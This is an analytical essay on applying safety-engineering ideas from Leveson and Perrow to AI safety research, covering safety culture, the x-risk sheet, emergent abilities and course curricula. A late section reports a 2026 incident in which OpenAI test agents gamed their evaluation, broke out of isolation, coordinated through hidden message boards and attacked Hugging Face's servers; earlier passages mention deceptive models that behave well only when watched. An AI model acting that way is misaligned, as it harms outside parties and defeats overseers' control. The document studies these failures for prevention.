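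The smoking example shows that a strict chain of events is a poor definition of causation. But researchers know that smoking is dangerous because they compared large numbers of smokers with non-smokers. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that nobody could do this for AI and existential risk, because nobody could make observations after an existential catastrophe, so they proposed looking for factors that had repeatedly helped in similar settings. This approach works only if AI companies are similar enough to those settings and safety scientists know what helped there. The second condition is less certain than Hendrycks and Woodside imply, because much of the evidence on high reliability organisations comes from places that researchers chose for their good records.

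One reader objected that they had dismissed reductionism too quickly. Epidemiologists successfully model epidemics, which are full of feedback, by writing equations for the parts and running them repeatedly. The objection is partly fair. Dividing a system causes trouble when the analyst leaves out the interactions between the parts, and even STPA begins by dividing a system into controllers and control actions.

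### Fourteen factors

Hendrycks and Woodside compiled an unsorted list of 14 sociotechnical factors from Perrow, La Porte, Leveson and others. The factors fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Outside pressures | Rules and regulations; social pressures; competition |
| Management | Pressure to deliver quickly; incentives, including retaliation against whistleblowers; the safety team's budget and computing power; the team's size; safety culture |
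| Operations | Alarm fatigue; cuts in inspection and preventive maintenance |
| Design | Lack of defence in depth; lack of redundancy; lack of fail-safes; the cost of safety mechanisms |

They adapted some of these to AI. A safety team needs money, but also computing power to run its experiments. They thought preventive maintenance was perhaps less relevant to a problem that lay mostly in the future, but warned that people who stopped monitoring models' abilities might be surprised by new ones.

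The list doesn't show which factor came from which author, so it hides some disagreements. It includes lack of redundancy as a danger, although Perrow and Leveson both thought engineers relied on redundancy too much. Hendrycks and Woodside also say little about how the 14 factors affect one another, although these interactions were the main reason for turning to systems theory. For example, a tight deadline leaves less time for inspection, and a long run of false alarms makes it easier for a manager to cut the inspection budget. A researcher could use the list to notice a missing factor but would need something like Leveson's control diagrams to trace these effects.

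A separate list for society as a whole includes better reasoning, more willingness to prepare for rare disasters, concern for a wider range of beings, and keeping malevolent people out of power. These may all matter, but they are much further from what Perrow and Leveson studied in plants and aircraft.

### Is safety culture the most important factor?

Hendrycks and Woodside gave safety culture the strongest endorsement on their list by quoting Leveson. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same quotation in the guide, which calls safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". They credit it to *Introduction to STAMP*, Leveson's presentation for the 2020 STAMP workshop. The posts add "contributing factor" after "important".

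Neither the guide nor the post cites a study that compares safety culture with the other factors, so the claim rests on Leveson's experience. In *Designing an Effective SMS* (a safety management system), slides for a later workshop, Leveson (2025) says that 45 years in the field have taught her that some organisations have many accidents while others have few or none. This pattern suggests that something about an organisation affects how many accidents it has, but it doesn't show whether that is its culture, its management structure, its budget or the kind of work it does.

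Leveson is more cautious about ranking the factors in her other slides. In the talk with the smoking example, she lists safety culture beside safety information systems, communication between controllers, and changes over time, and does not indicate that any one matters most. In 2025 she treats safety culture as one of three parts of a safety management system, along with a management structure and a supply of information to make that structure work.

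The ranking also fits badly with the argument it supports. If accidents come from interacting factors, the best factor to fix depends on the state of the others. Staff may feel free to report problems, but this does little good if the safety team has no money to investigate them. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warn against focusing on "the most important one" and neglecting the rest. Leveson's remark is more convincing as advice about where managers should start than as a finding about how many accidents each factor causes.

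### From the company to the research community

Marais and Leveson treat common flaws in safety culture as patterns of organisational behaviour that often lead to accidents. According to Leveson, top management establishes the culture by setting goals, providing resources, rewarding staff for safety work and showing that it is willing to hear bad news.

Hendrycks and Woodside's main evidence of a deficient safety culture was how ML researchers reacted to the subject of safety. They wrote that many rolled their eyes when asked about alignment or safety, and that anyone who went straight to existential risk was likely to meet social disapproval. These researchers worked for many universities and companies, and most did not operate dangerous systems. In this passage, safety culture is closer to the reputation of safety as a subject among ML researchers.

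Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field lacked funding for safety work and interesting, well-defined safety problems that researchers could start on immediately. They proposed metrics that would define problems clearly, along with funding, workshops and prizes. They expected safety to become a community norm only after researchers had seen what safety work looked like and found it easy to do.

Hendrycks and Woodside paid particular attention to leading researchers. Experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming so expensive that very few people would decide which ones to run, and most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety. Money alone would not win them over. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, all still held academic posts, although companies would have paid them more. Leading researchers were drawn to interesting problems and tended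 to dismiss complaints from anyone who had contributed little to the field. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised safety advocates to contribute much more than they complained.

They also thought that working on some technical problems was better for safety culture than working on others. Researchers who try to make a system highly reliable have to think about rare failures, which they could ignore if they were only raising its average accuracy. They considered work on teaching AI systems human values necessary too, but less useful for improving the culture.

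The guide uses both meanings of safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika define it as the attitudes of a system's creators, but they also advise researchers to improve it by publishing good datasets and benchmarks. They analyse five ML papers and claim a benefit to safety culture for four of them. They describe the benefit of one as "field-building through creating a metric". They pair safety culture with consensus in the research community for another, a mathematical paper on why AI agents might seek power. They don't name an organisation whose culture would change for any of the four papers.

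Attitudes in the research community matter partly because researchers take their habits with them when they move into companies. Someone who has spent years on rare failures may be more likely to ask about them before a launch, though the company can still overrule that person. Leveson also wants to reward safety work, as a prize does.

Leveson describes three layers of culture, from top to bottom: visible artefacts, rules and practices, and values and deep assumptions. She argues that changing only the top two layers has little lasting impact, and that the same is true of trying to change a culture without changing its surroundings. Benchmarks and workshops belong mostly to the upper layers. They might gradually change values, but the evidence would have to come from how researchers later acted, especially when safety conflicted with their other goals.

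A reader of the post asked who would make competing companies adopt a safety culture, since a rival could put the same effort into capabilities and overtake a company that did. Hendrycks and Woodside had included competition and regulation in their list but offered no mechanism for enforcing a safety culture across rival companies. Leveson usually answers that safety and productivity go together, because preventing accidents lowers costs in the long run. This argument is most persuasive when the company that causes an accident pays for it, but a company that puts everybody at risk bears only a small part of the possible harm.

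Hendrycks and Woodside give some attention to organisations. They recommend four of the five habits that Weick and Sutcliffe ascribed to high reliability organisations, along with loosely defined structures that let news travel throughout an organisation without following a fixed chain of reporting. This is good advice for an AI company, but it doesn't fit a research community, which has no operations to watch or chain of reporting to loosen.

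### Are critics a threat to safety culture?

Hendrycks and Woodside also wrote that some criticisms of AI safety "threaten to derail safety culture". By their account, these critics believed that AI safety drew attention away from fairness and bias in AI and gave too little weight to present inequalities of power, which the critics saw as the root cause of the world's problems. Some also objected to the influence of billionaires who funded effective altruism, to calculations involving vast numbers of future people, and to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

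The critics' position is stronger than this short summary suggests. The predictive policing software that Dobbe described can harm people now, and its feedback loop makes it an obvious subject for systems theory. Systemic factors also include who decides what a system is for and whether the people it affects can challenge it. The question about donors was also reasonable, because a small field with few funders may come to favour the problems those funders find interesting.

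None of this shows that researchers should ignore dangers that have yet to appear. Hendrycks and Woodside could also fairly worry that a hostile public argument would keep ML researchers away from the subject. But people who doubt their priorities can still care a great deal about preventing harm. Leveson says an effective safety culture includes a willingness to hear bad news, and warns of a "culture of denial" in which managers hear only good news because that is what they want. When safety culture means sympathy for one research programme, the programme's supporters can easily mistake criticism of it for indifference to safety.

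### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned much of this thinking into a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet. It has 15 questions, seven with written answers and eight with checkboxes. It is not scored, and the instructions warn that no single answer determines whether the work is relevant to existential risk.

Researchers first explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk. They then list its direct effects, meaning the hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it addresses. Suggested examples include AI systems that seek power, deceive people, collude or spread copies of themselves. A separate question covers diffuse effects, the contributing factors that the work improves indirectly. Suggestions here include practices of high reliability organisations, such as studying near misses, rotating jobs and letting operators with relevant expertise make decisions. Researchers also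 describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life.

The next boxes cover possible weaknesses. Researchers tick them if their results are fragile, if no practical system is likely to do the task much better than people, if the approach depends strongly on human experts or human reliability, or if it makes a system less capable or less profitable. The box on human reliability comes from a rule that any system depending on human reliability is unreliable. This rule conflicts with the question on diffuse effects, which would count giving expert operators more power to decide as an advantage.

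The next six questions cover capabilities externalities. Researchers explain why the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then argue the opposite by naming a way it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risk closer. They tick one box if the work advances ordinary capabilities research and another if it helps with general goals such as planning, efficiency or following instructions. Two more boxes cover whether general intelligence or education strongly predicts the same skill in people, and whether the safety gain depends on making AI more capable. Researchers can note uncertainties in the last question.

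The line between direct and diffuse effects is less clear than the sheet suggests. *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), an attendee's account of the workshop at which Leveson spoke, explains that in safety engineering a state of the software is never a hazard, although software can contribute to one. In its example, the hazard is two cars being closer together than the minimum separation. By this standard, a deceptive model is not yet a hazard, but the hazard might be that such a model controls a power grid and nobody can take control back. Much of what the sheet treats as direct would then be one of several contributing factors, as would the decision to connect the model to the grid.

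### Filling in the sheet for an anomaly detector

The guide uses anomaly detection as its running example, and one of the completed sheets is for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. They found that exposing anomaly detectors to varied real outliers during training made them much better at detecting kinds of anomaly not included in that training. This held for several types of detector and data.

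Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the method directly reduces exposure to hazards by helping people detect emergent behaviour, extreme events, colluding AI systems and malicious use. In their scenario, weapons capable of mass harm have become easy to obtain, and a detector flags suspicious behaviour before anyone uses them. If the weapons are AI systems, they may be hiding, so detection could be essential.

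They name eight diffuse effects: better monitoring tools, defence in depth, less human error, incident reports, audits, anomaly reports, greater situational awareness, and the study of near misses.

They also consider that a totalitarian government might use anomaly detectors to entrench itself. Better detectors might also contribute to active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from, and this could make AI more capable. But they leave the box for general capabilities unticked because researchers in anomaly detection and active learning had exchanged few ideas.

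Experiments support the claim about detecting new anomalies, but the eight diffuse effects are predictions about organisations, and the form requires no evidence for them. For example, a detector's alert leads to a useful incident report only if someone records it, isn't punished for doing so, and passes it to a person who can act on it. The form has no question about who would use the method, how large an effect to expect, or what observation would show that there was no effect, so a researcher can claim eight diffuse effects almost as easily as one.

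Their sheet for adversarial training handles a systemic factor better. Researchers using this method, which comes from a paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, train a model on inputs altered to fool it, which makes it harder to attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick the box for competitive pressures because the method makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and considerably more expensive to train. They add that most image classifiers in real use do without it for these and similar reasons. They connect a measurable property of the method to a decision that companies make, and they can suggest making the method cheaper as a sensible next step.

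Leveson warns of a "culture of paperwork", where people assume that enough documents make a product safe. She complains that a separate group often writes these documents, with little contact with the designers. Researchers who complete the x-risk sheet for their own work avoid that problem but have an interest in a favourable result. Leveson also recommends that safety assessors look for evidence that a design is unsafe. The boxes for weaknesses and the question about speeding up capabilities follow this principle, but the questions on direct and diffuse effects mostly prompt researchers to list benefits.

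### Could almost any project claim diffuse benefits?

Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with only an indirect connection to existential risk could drift from its original goal, especially if the people doing it cared less about that goal. Even researchers who had started with the goal might come to pursue substitutes that no longer served it. Hendrycks and Woodside still expected researchers to understand the links, direct or indirect, between their work and its intended effects, and they wanted people motivated by existential risk to keep checking that a field remained relevant.

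This answer relies heavily on the judgement of a small group. Hendrycks and Woodside also say that a good account of a project's impact may be hard to explain quickly to someone without the right background. This is true of much research, but it makes drift harder for outsiders to notice.

Researchers could look for intermediate results without waiting for a catastrophe. If they claim that a benchmark will improve safety culture, they can check whether anyone at an AI company uses it and whether a bad score has ever delayed a release. If they claim that a detector will reduce alarm fatigue, they can measure how often operators ignore its alerts. These results would not prove that the research had reduced existential risk, but a project that produced none of them after several years would have a weak claim to diffuse impact.

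### Spreading the bets

Hendrycks and Woodside also used ideas about complex systems to argue that a research field should support several approaches, as an investor holds several assets, even though an individual researcher may do best to specialise. As a warning, they cited AI safety's earlier concentration on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn through trial and reward. In 2022 they thought the field would have done far better if more people had worked on deep learning earlier.

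One reader objected to the comparison with investing. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to make their returns less variable. If the only aim is to make an existential catastrophe less likely, there is no reason to accept a worse average result for lower variability. The relevant measure is how much each additional researcher reduces the chance of catastrophe, and a tiny field might even benefit from grouping people together until they can work productively.

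Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two approaches, and one success is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The first approach has a 40 per cent chance of success if all 100 work on it, and the second has a 30 per cent chance if all 100 work on it instead. The approaches succeed or fail independently.

| How the chance of success grows with staff | All 100 on the first approach | 50 on each |
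|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 40% | 32% |
| With the square root of the number of staff | 40% | 43% |

In the first row, splitting the researchers makes a catastrophe more likely. In the second, splitting them helps because the early recruits to each approach contribute more than the later ones. The case for diversification therefore depends on diminishing returns, and it would be weaker if the same mistaken assumption could ruin both approaches. The reader accepted that trying several approaches could still be worthwhile because of what the field would learn.

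Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that safety depends on many variables that multiply. A technical solution has little value if it is too expensive, or if the company that builds the most advanced system has no interest in using it. This is a better reason to diversify than the comparison with investing, because a field that supplies only one of several necessary things will fail. But multiplication alone does not determine how to divide the effort, since a large improvement in one variable can help as much as small improvements in several. The choice again depends on which improvements are easiest to make.

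### A system more intelligent than its controllers

Another reader doubted that systems theory would apply to advanced AI at all. People developed it for systems that humans build and run, and its users improve those systems by learning from failures. A sufficiently powerful AI might exceed human intelligence, and its first serious failure might leave nobody able to learn from it.

The lack of a second chance after a catastrophe is a reason to study smaller failures. Leveson says that a major loss virtually always has precursors, although people may struggle to distinguish them from noise. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that catastrophes can be avoided even though some failures cannot. They recommend making today's simpler systems safe and then scaling them up carefully. This reasoning holds as long as small failures resemble the large one and people can see them. It may not hold for deceptive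 AI, which Hendrycks and Mazeika compare to Volkswagen programming its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. A system that behaved well whenever anyone was watching would leave fewer near misses to study.

The reader also asked whether systems theory meant handing control to a superior AI, because they thought it required a better entity to control a worse one, as a government controls companies. It doesn't, because controllers don't have to be better than what they control. In Leveson's model, they need authority, feedback and a good enough picture of what they control. Air traffic controllers don't have to fly better than the pilots they direct, and a regulator may know less engineering than the company it licenses.

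An AI that could mislead its controllers would threaten all three, but STAMP does not assume that feedback is honest. Leveson applies it to Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges by making them spin too fast. The safety constraint is that the centrifuges must never exceed their maximum speed. The controller might order them to speed up because it wrongly believes they are below that limit, and either an accident or an attacker could cause that false belief. Possible defences include a mechanical limiter and an analogue speed gauge, which don't depend on keeping the intruder out or trusting the software.

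AI developers could use similar limits on what a system can reach or change, even if they cannot tell whether its answers are honest. They would have to know which states are dangerous and keep the system from removing the limits. A centrifuge has one obvious speed limit, but nobody can write a complete list of limits in advance for an AI system with undiscovered abilities.

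## What is an emergent hazard, in a model and in an organisation?

ML researchers often call such undiscovered abilities "emergent", a word safety scientists were already using for something else. The 2022 guide uses the word in both senses, which a student could easily confuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika follow Leveson in calling safety "an emergent property" of a sociotechnical system. They also warn of "emergent functionality", meaning that a model may behave in unexpected and qualitatively different ways as it becomes more competent.

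Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it belongs to the whole system. Emergence in this sense doesn't require growth or surprise, so safety is emergent even in a small, old plant that its engineers understand perfectly. Perrow's normal accidents do depend on surprise, because they come from interactions that nobody foresaw.

In ML, "emergent" usually describes a capability that appears as a model gets bigger. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They added that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The same work quotes an older definition from the study of complex systems, in which emergent properties cannot be understood by analysing single components. Wei and colleagues compare models of different sizes rather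 than a whole with its parts.

The meaning of "emergent" that people learn affects where they look for danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika list emergent functionality among the risks of an individual AI system. Someone who learned the ML meaning will examine the model, while someone who learned Leveson's will also examine whoever is supposed to control it.

### The 2021 definition and its examples

In an appendix to the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues list five abstract hazards: emergence, known unknowns, unknown unknowns, long tails, and adversaries and deception. They define an emergent hazard as one that arises when a system grows or its parts are combined, and that exists neither in smaller versions of the system nor in the parts. This definition covers the ML meaning and can also include Perrow's interactions. They admit that their categories overlap, since a newly emerged hazard is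 an unknown unknown until somebody detects it.

Their examples are mostly about single models. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared with increased size, is a little like emergence in Leveson's sense, because no single weight in the model can add. But the model can add wherever it runs, whereas safety depends on the surroundings. A model that can write malicious code is much safer in a sealed laboratory than on an open network, though its ability is the same in both.

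Another example is sudden generalisation late in training. Researchers had seen a model's training loss, its error on the examples it was learning from, stay steady while its performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect. This doesn't quite fit the agenda's definition, since the model had not grown and nobody had combined any parts. It resembles Three Mile Island in that the operators there also relied on a reading that didn't show them what they needed to know. But Perrow's accidents start with failures, and here nothing had failed, since the model had only become better at its task.

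The example closest to Perrow is harmless. After the release of a model that handled both images and text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. The improvement came from an interaction that the model's makers had not planned, without any change to the model.

### Screening models for dangerous abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that developers cannot safely release a model without knowing what it can do. They suggested that large research groups start scanning their models for abilities nobody had yet observed, with a changing set of tests. The tests would check whether a model could run a user's malicious code, produce illegal content, or write convincing but false text on any subject. Researchers might also learn to predict a model's abilities from its weights alone, which could reveal abilities that ordinary requests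 don't bring out.

They also wanted evidence that the tests worked. Researchers could hide a known ability in a model and see whether the screening found it. If screening found a dangerous ability, developers could train the model to forget it, but they might struggle to tell whether the ability was gone or only better hidden. A model might also behave differently when observed. The authors mention simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were being monitored and "play dead".

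Anomaly detectors would monitor for what the screening missed. The agenda's table of problems and hazards lists 12 research problems, and anomaly detection is one of the six that help with emergence. ML for cybersecurity is not one of the six.

The agenda's definition includes hazards that arise when parts are combined, but its screening proposals deal with one model at a time. They are better suited to hazards that appear as models grow. A laboratory can test each new model before release, but testing one copy won't show what a thousand copies might do together.

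Hendrycks and Woodside advise scaling up safe systems carefully. The website of Hendrycks's textbook, AI Safety Book, also warns that new properties can "switch on" as a system grows, so a small system's safety does not guarantee that a large one will be safe.

### Are the sudden jumps real?

The case for screening seemed stronger because new abilities appeared to emerge without warning. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues identified many tasks in 2022 on which models performed at chance level up to a certain size and then improved rapidly, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ganguli and colleagues argued the same year that dangerous capabilities might appear just as suddenly.

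In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a number with *L* digits, and has a chance *p* of getting each digit right. If the digits are independent and only a perfect answer counts, its chance of scoring is *p* to the power *L*. Some invented figures for a ten-digit answer show the effect:

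| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Counting correct digits would show steady progress, but counting only perfect answers would show almost no success in the first two models and then a leap. A small test makes the leap look even sharper, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

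*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Schaeffer and his co-authors re-scored results from the GPT-3 family of models and found that the sharp jumps gave way to smoother curves. They also found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, showed no emergent abilities. The survey questions how they defined a jump. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, their method would divide the total rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points. The result, 8.5, would be below their threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

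Other researchers looked for jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, and the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

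*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. A developer who screens one trained model may therefore learn less than expected about the next one trained in the same way.

By 2026 the argument had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside models during training. Researchers still could not tell which changes in behaviour reflected a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claim of emergence means little until someone specifies the series of models, the data and the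 metric.

Schaeffer's explanation works best for tasks like arithmetic, one of the agenda's two main examples, because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The other example, sudden generalisation, is better evidence of a real change, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a transition during training.

A smooth curve helps safety mainly by giving warning, but it doesn't make the harm gradual. A password with nine of its ten characters right opens nothing, and an attack program that almost works also fails. Developers therefore need the continuous measure to anticipate an ability and the all-or-nothing one to tell when a model has it.

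### The Hugging Face incident

None of this applies to hazards that come from combining parts. OpenAI had a serious accident of that kind in July 2026, while testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

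According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of their efforts improved their scores.

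### Was the fault in the agents, the group or the company?

An analysis of single agents explains how the trouble started. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the computers they ran on, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an agent was nearly 50 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as any given solved one.

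Other evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during the test. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, so the cause is unlikely to lie only in one company's procedures.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. In another case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and it paused. It carried on after another agent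 posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hendrycks's textbook website describes a close parallel to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but excused any man who could prove that a woman had refused to marry him, so bachelors paid women to say they had refused them. Nobody organised this, and it would have continued even if some of the people involved had stopped. OpenAI's agents also faced a rule they could not satisfy honestly and found others in the same position, but they later organised themselves far more than the bachelors did.

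It is unclear whether this was an emergent hazard by the 2021 definition. The organised attack came from combining agents, as the definition requires, but a single agent had already tried to get around its restrictions on 8 May, before any messages existed. Part of the danger was therefore present in individual agents. Screening agents one at a time could have found the tendency to cheat, but would have given little idea of the scale.

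Perrow's theory also fits only in part. OpenAI had provided a shared service for installing software, and the agents used it to pass messages. A part that serves two purposes is one of Perrow's signs of complexity. But he expected trouble in a tightly coupled system to spread before anyone could understand it, and OpenAI had weeks to understand this trouble.

An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message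 board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another message board.

That failed repair is the best reason to prefer an organisational explanation. OpenAI fixed the parts it knew were faulty but left the unsolvable tasks and the agents' reasons to cooperate in place. The people deciding whether to restart misunderstood what they were restarting. In Leveson's terms, the safety constraint was that agents must stay isolated, and the feedback that it had been broken did not reach the controllers who needed it. OpenAI had also chosen not to run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

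The organisational explanation can include the other two, because the company set the tasks, trained the agents and chose the safeguards, but the other two are still needed. Without METR's account of the messages, for example, a manager might conclude that better passwords would have been enough.

OpenAI's remedies cover all three levels. It is training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It is also setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives them the authority to act, which the 2021 agenda's proposals for better detectors did not include.

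The organisational explanation still has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside METR's scope, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew comes from the company itself. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. It is therefore hard to say whether the on-call staff let the test continue because of a deadline, because the alert looked routine, or because nobody had told them what had happened in May. Those causes would need different remedies. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) recommends a culture in which employees can raise concerns early. But somebody at OpenAI had noticed the problem early, and it is not known whether fear or poor communication kept the news from spreading.

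Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look clearer than they may have been. An investigator can find an ignored alert before almost any accident, much as Rasmussen thought one could always find a broken rule. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received that spring and how many had proved harmless.

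## How did other courses and scholars of the time treat sociotechnical safety?

Students in Nancy Leveson's system safety course at MIT learned safety science largely by practising it, whereas students on the ML safety course heard about accident models in one lecture and answered written questions. In the second session of Leveson's course, students presented the causes they had found for an accident. Hindsight bias came up during these presentations, which was timely because people who have just read about an accident tend to think its causes were obvious all along.

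### Exercises in Leveson's course

MIT published the course's syllabus for autumn 2012. Thirteen assignments made up half of each student's grade, and two exams and a final project made up the rest. Students analysed a real accident report with CAST, an accident-investigation procedure that Leveson built on STAMP. They then learned older hazard-analysis methods, including FMEA and fault trees, and the limitations of each, before spending several sessions on STPA. They presented their work to the class in about six of the 26 sessions.

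Organisations received more attention than in the ML safety course, which had no separate lecture on how organisations manage safety. In 2012, students watched a video about Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, and discussed the management factors they had noticed. The 2016 reading list from MIT OpenCourseWare has four sessions on operations, regulation, management and the SUBSAFE submarine programme.

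The accidents in Leveson's course were real, but some of the systems in the hazard analyses may never have been built, since the syllabus mentions only "systems designs". The syllabus doesn't show how well students did the analyses or whether they later used the methods in their jobs. Leveson had a whole term for the subject, while Hendrycks gave it three of his 23 lectures, so he could hardly have set as many exercises.

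### A hazard analysis of a fraud-scoring program

Dobbe describes how an ML model that scored benefit claims for fraud risk contributed to a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families went deep into debt and had to sell their homes. The table applies STPA to an imaginary government agency that uses a similar model.

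| Step | Fraud-scoring program | In the ML safety course? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Honest families lose income, homes or health; the state loses money to fraud | Partly, when students considered how severe a risk was |
| Hazards | The agency treats an honest family as fraudulent while the family has no quick way to correct the mistake | Yes, but in the everyday sense of a source of danger |
| Control structure | Parliament sets rules for the agency, managers direct caseworkers, and caseworkers use the model's scores to decide on payments; appeals and complaints travel back up | Not in the outline, though the lecture introduced STAMP |
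| Unsafe control actions | A caseworker stops payments because of a score alone; nobody restores them after a successful appeal; a review comes too late; the agency goes on collecting a debt while an appeal is pending | Not in the outline |
| Causal scenarios | The model learned from past investigations that concentrated on poor families; caseworkers see a score without reasons; the legal department never tells the developers about lost appeals | Only for faults inside a model, such as trojans |

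When the caseworker stops payments because of a high score, an analyst would ask why this seemed reasonable at the time. Perhaps everyone in the office believes the program is rarely wrong, because few families appeal. But a family that can't afford a lawyer may not appeal even when it is innocent, so the agency often doesn't hear from the families it harms most. The analyst can turn this into constraints on the agency. Caseworkers must give a family the chance to reply before they stop a payment, and someone must regularly re-examine a sample of cases that nobody appealed.

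An ML student would more naturally try to improve the model, but that might help less than expected. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of the flagged families have done nothing wrong. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave 2,475 honest families flagged, nearly three times the number of fraudulent ones. The right to reply gives every honest family flagged some protection, whatever the error rate.

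This sketch benefits from hindsight, since anyone who knows the Dutch case can guess which scenarios to look for. A fairer test of STPA would be to have analysts study a product before release and later compare their scenarios with whatever went wrong.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

Hendrycks and his colleagues had recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals to anyone who wanted a conceptual overview. The course was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Richard Ngo's October 2021 announcement, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, put the latest round at about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants met weekly in small groups to discuss readings on how AI systems might acquire harmful goals and how researchers might train them differently.

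None of the core readings in that outline was about accidents in other industries or how organisations run hazardous technology. Governance came in the last of the seven weeks, with four core readings that Ngo expected to take a little over two hours. Ngo's late-2022 version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, combined governance with mathematical theories of agents and advice on careers. It kept only two of the four governance readings as core readings, and these took 50 minutes, about 8 per cent of the core reading time over the seven weeks. The organisers were still interested in governance, however, and in *AI Governance Course* they announced a separate programme with eight weeks of readings on it.

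The 2022 version raised structural risk, the danger that AI will change competition and incentives in harmful ways without any single accident or misuse. Facilitators could ask participants how worried they were about structural risk compared with misuse and accidents. In an optional exercise, participants considered what keeps profit-seeking companies from catastrophic misbehaviour, and whether the same things would restrain AI systems that seek influence. The exercise seems close to Rasmussen's concerns, but the reading list included nothing by him, Leveson or Perrow. Participants would have met safety science mainly through two optional readings, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and the guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika.

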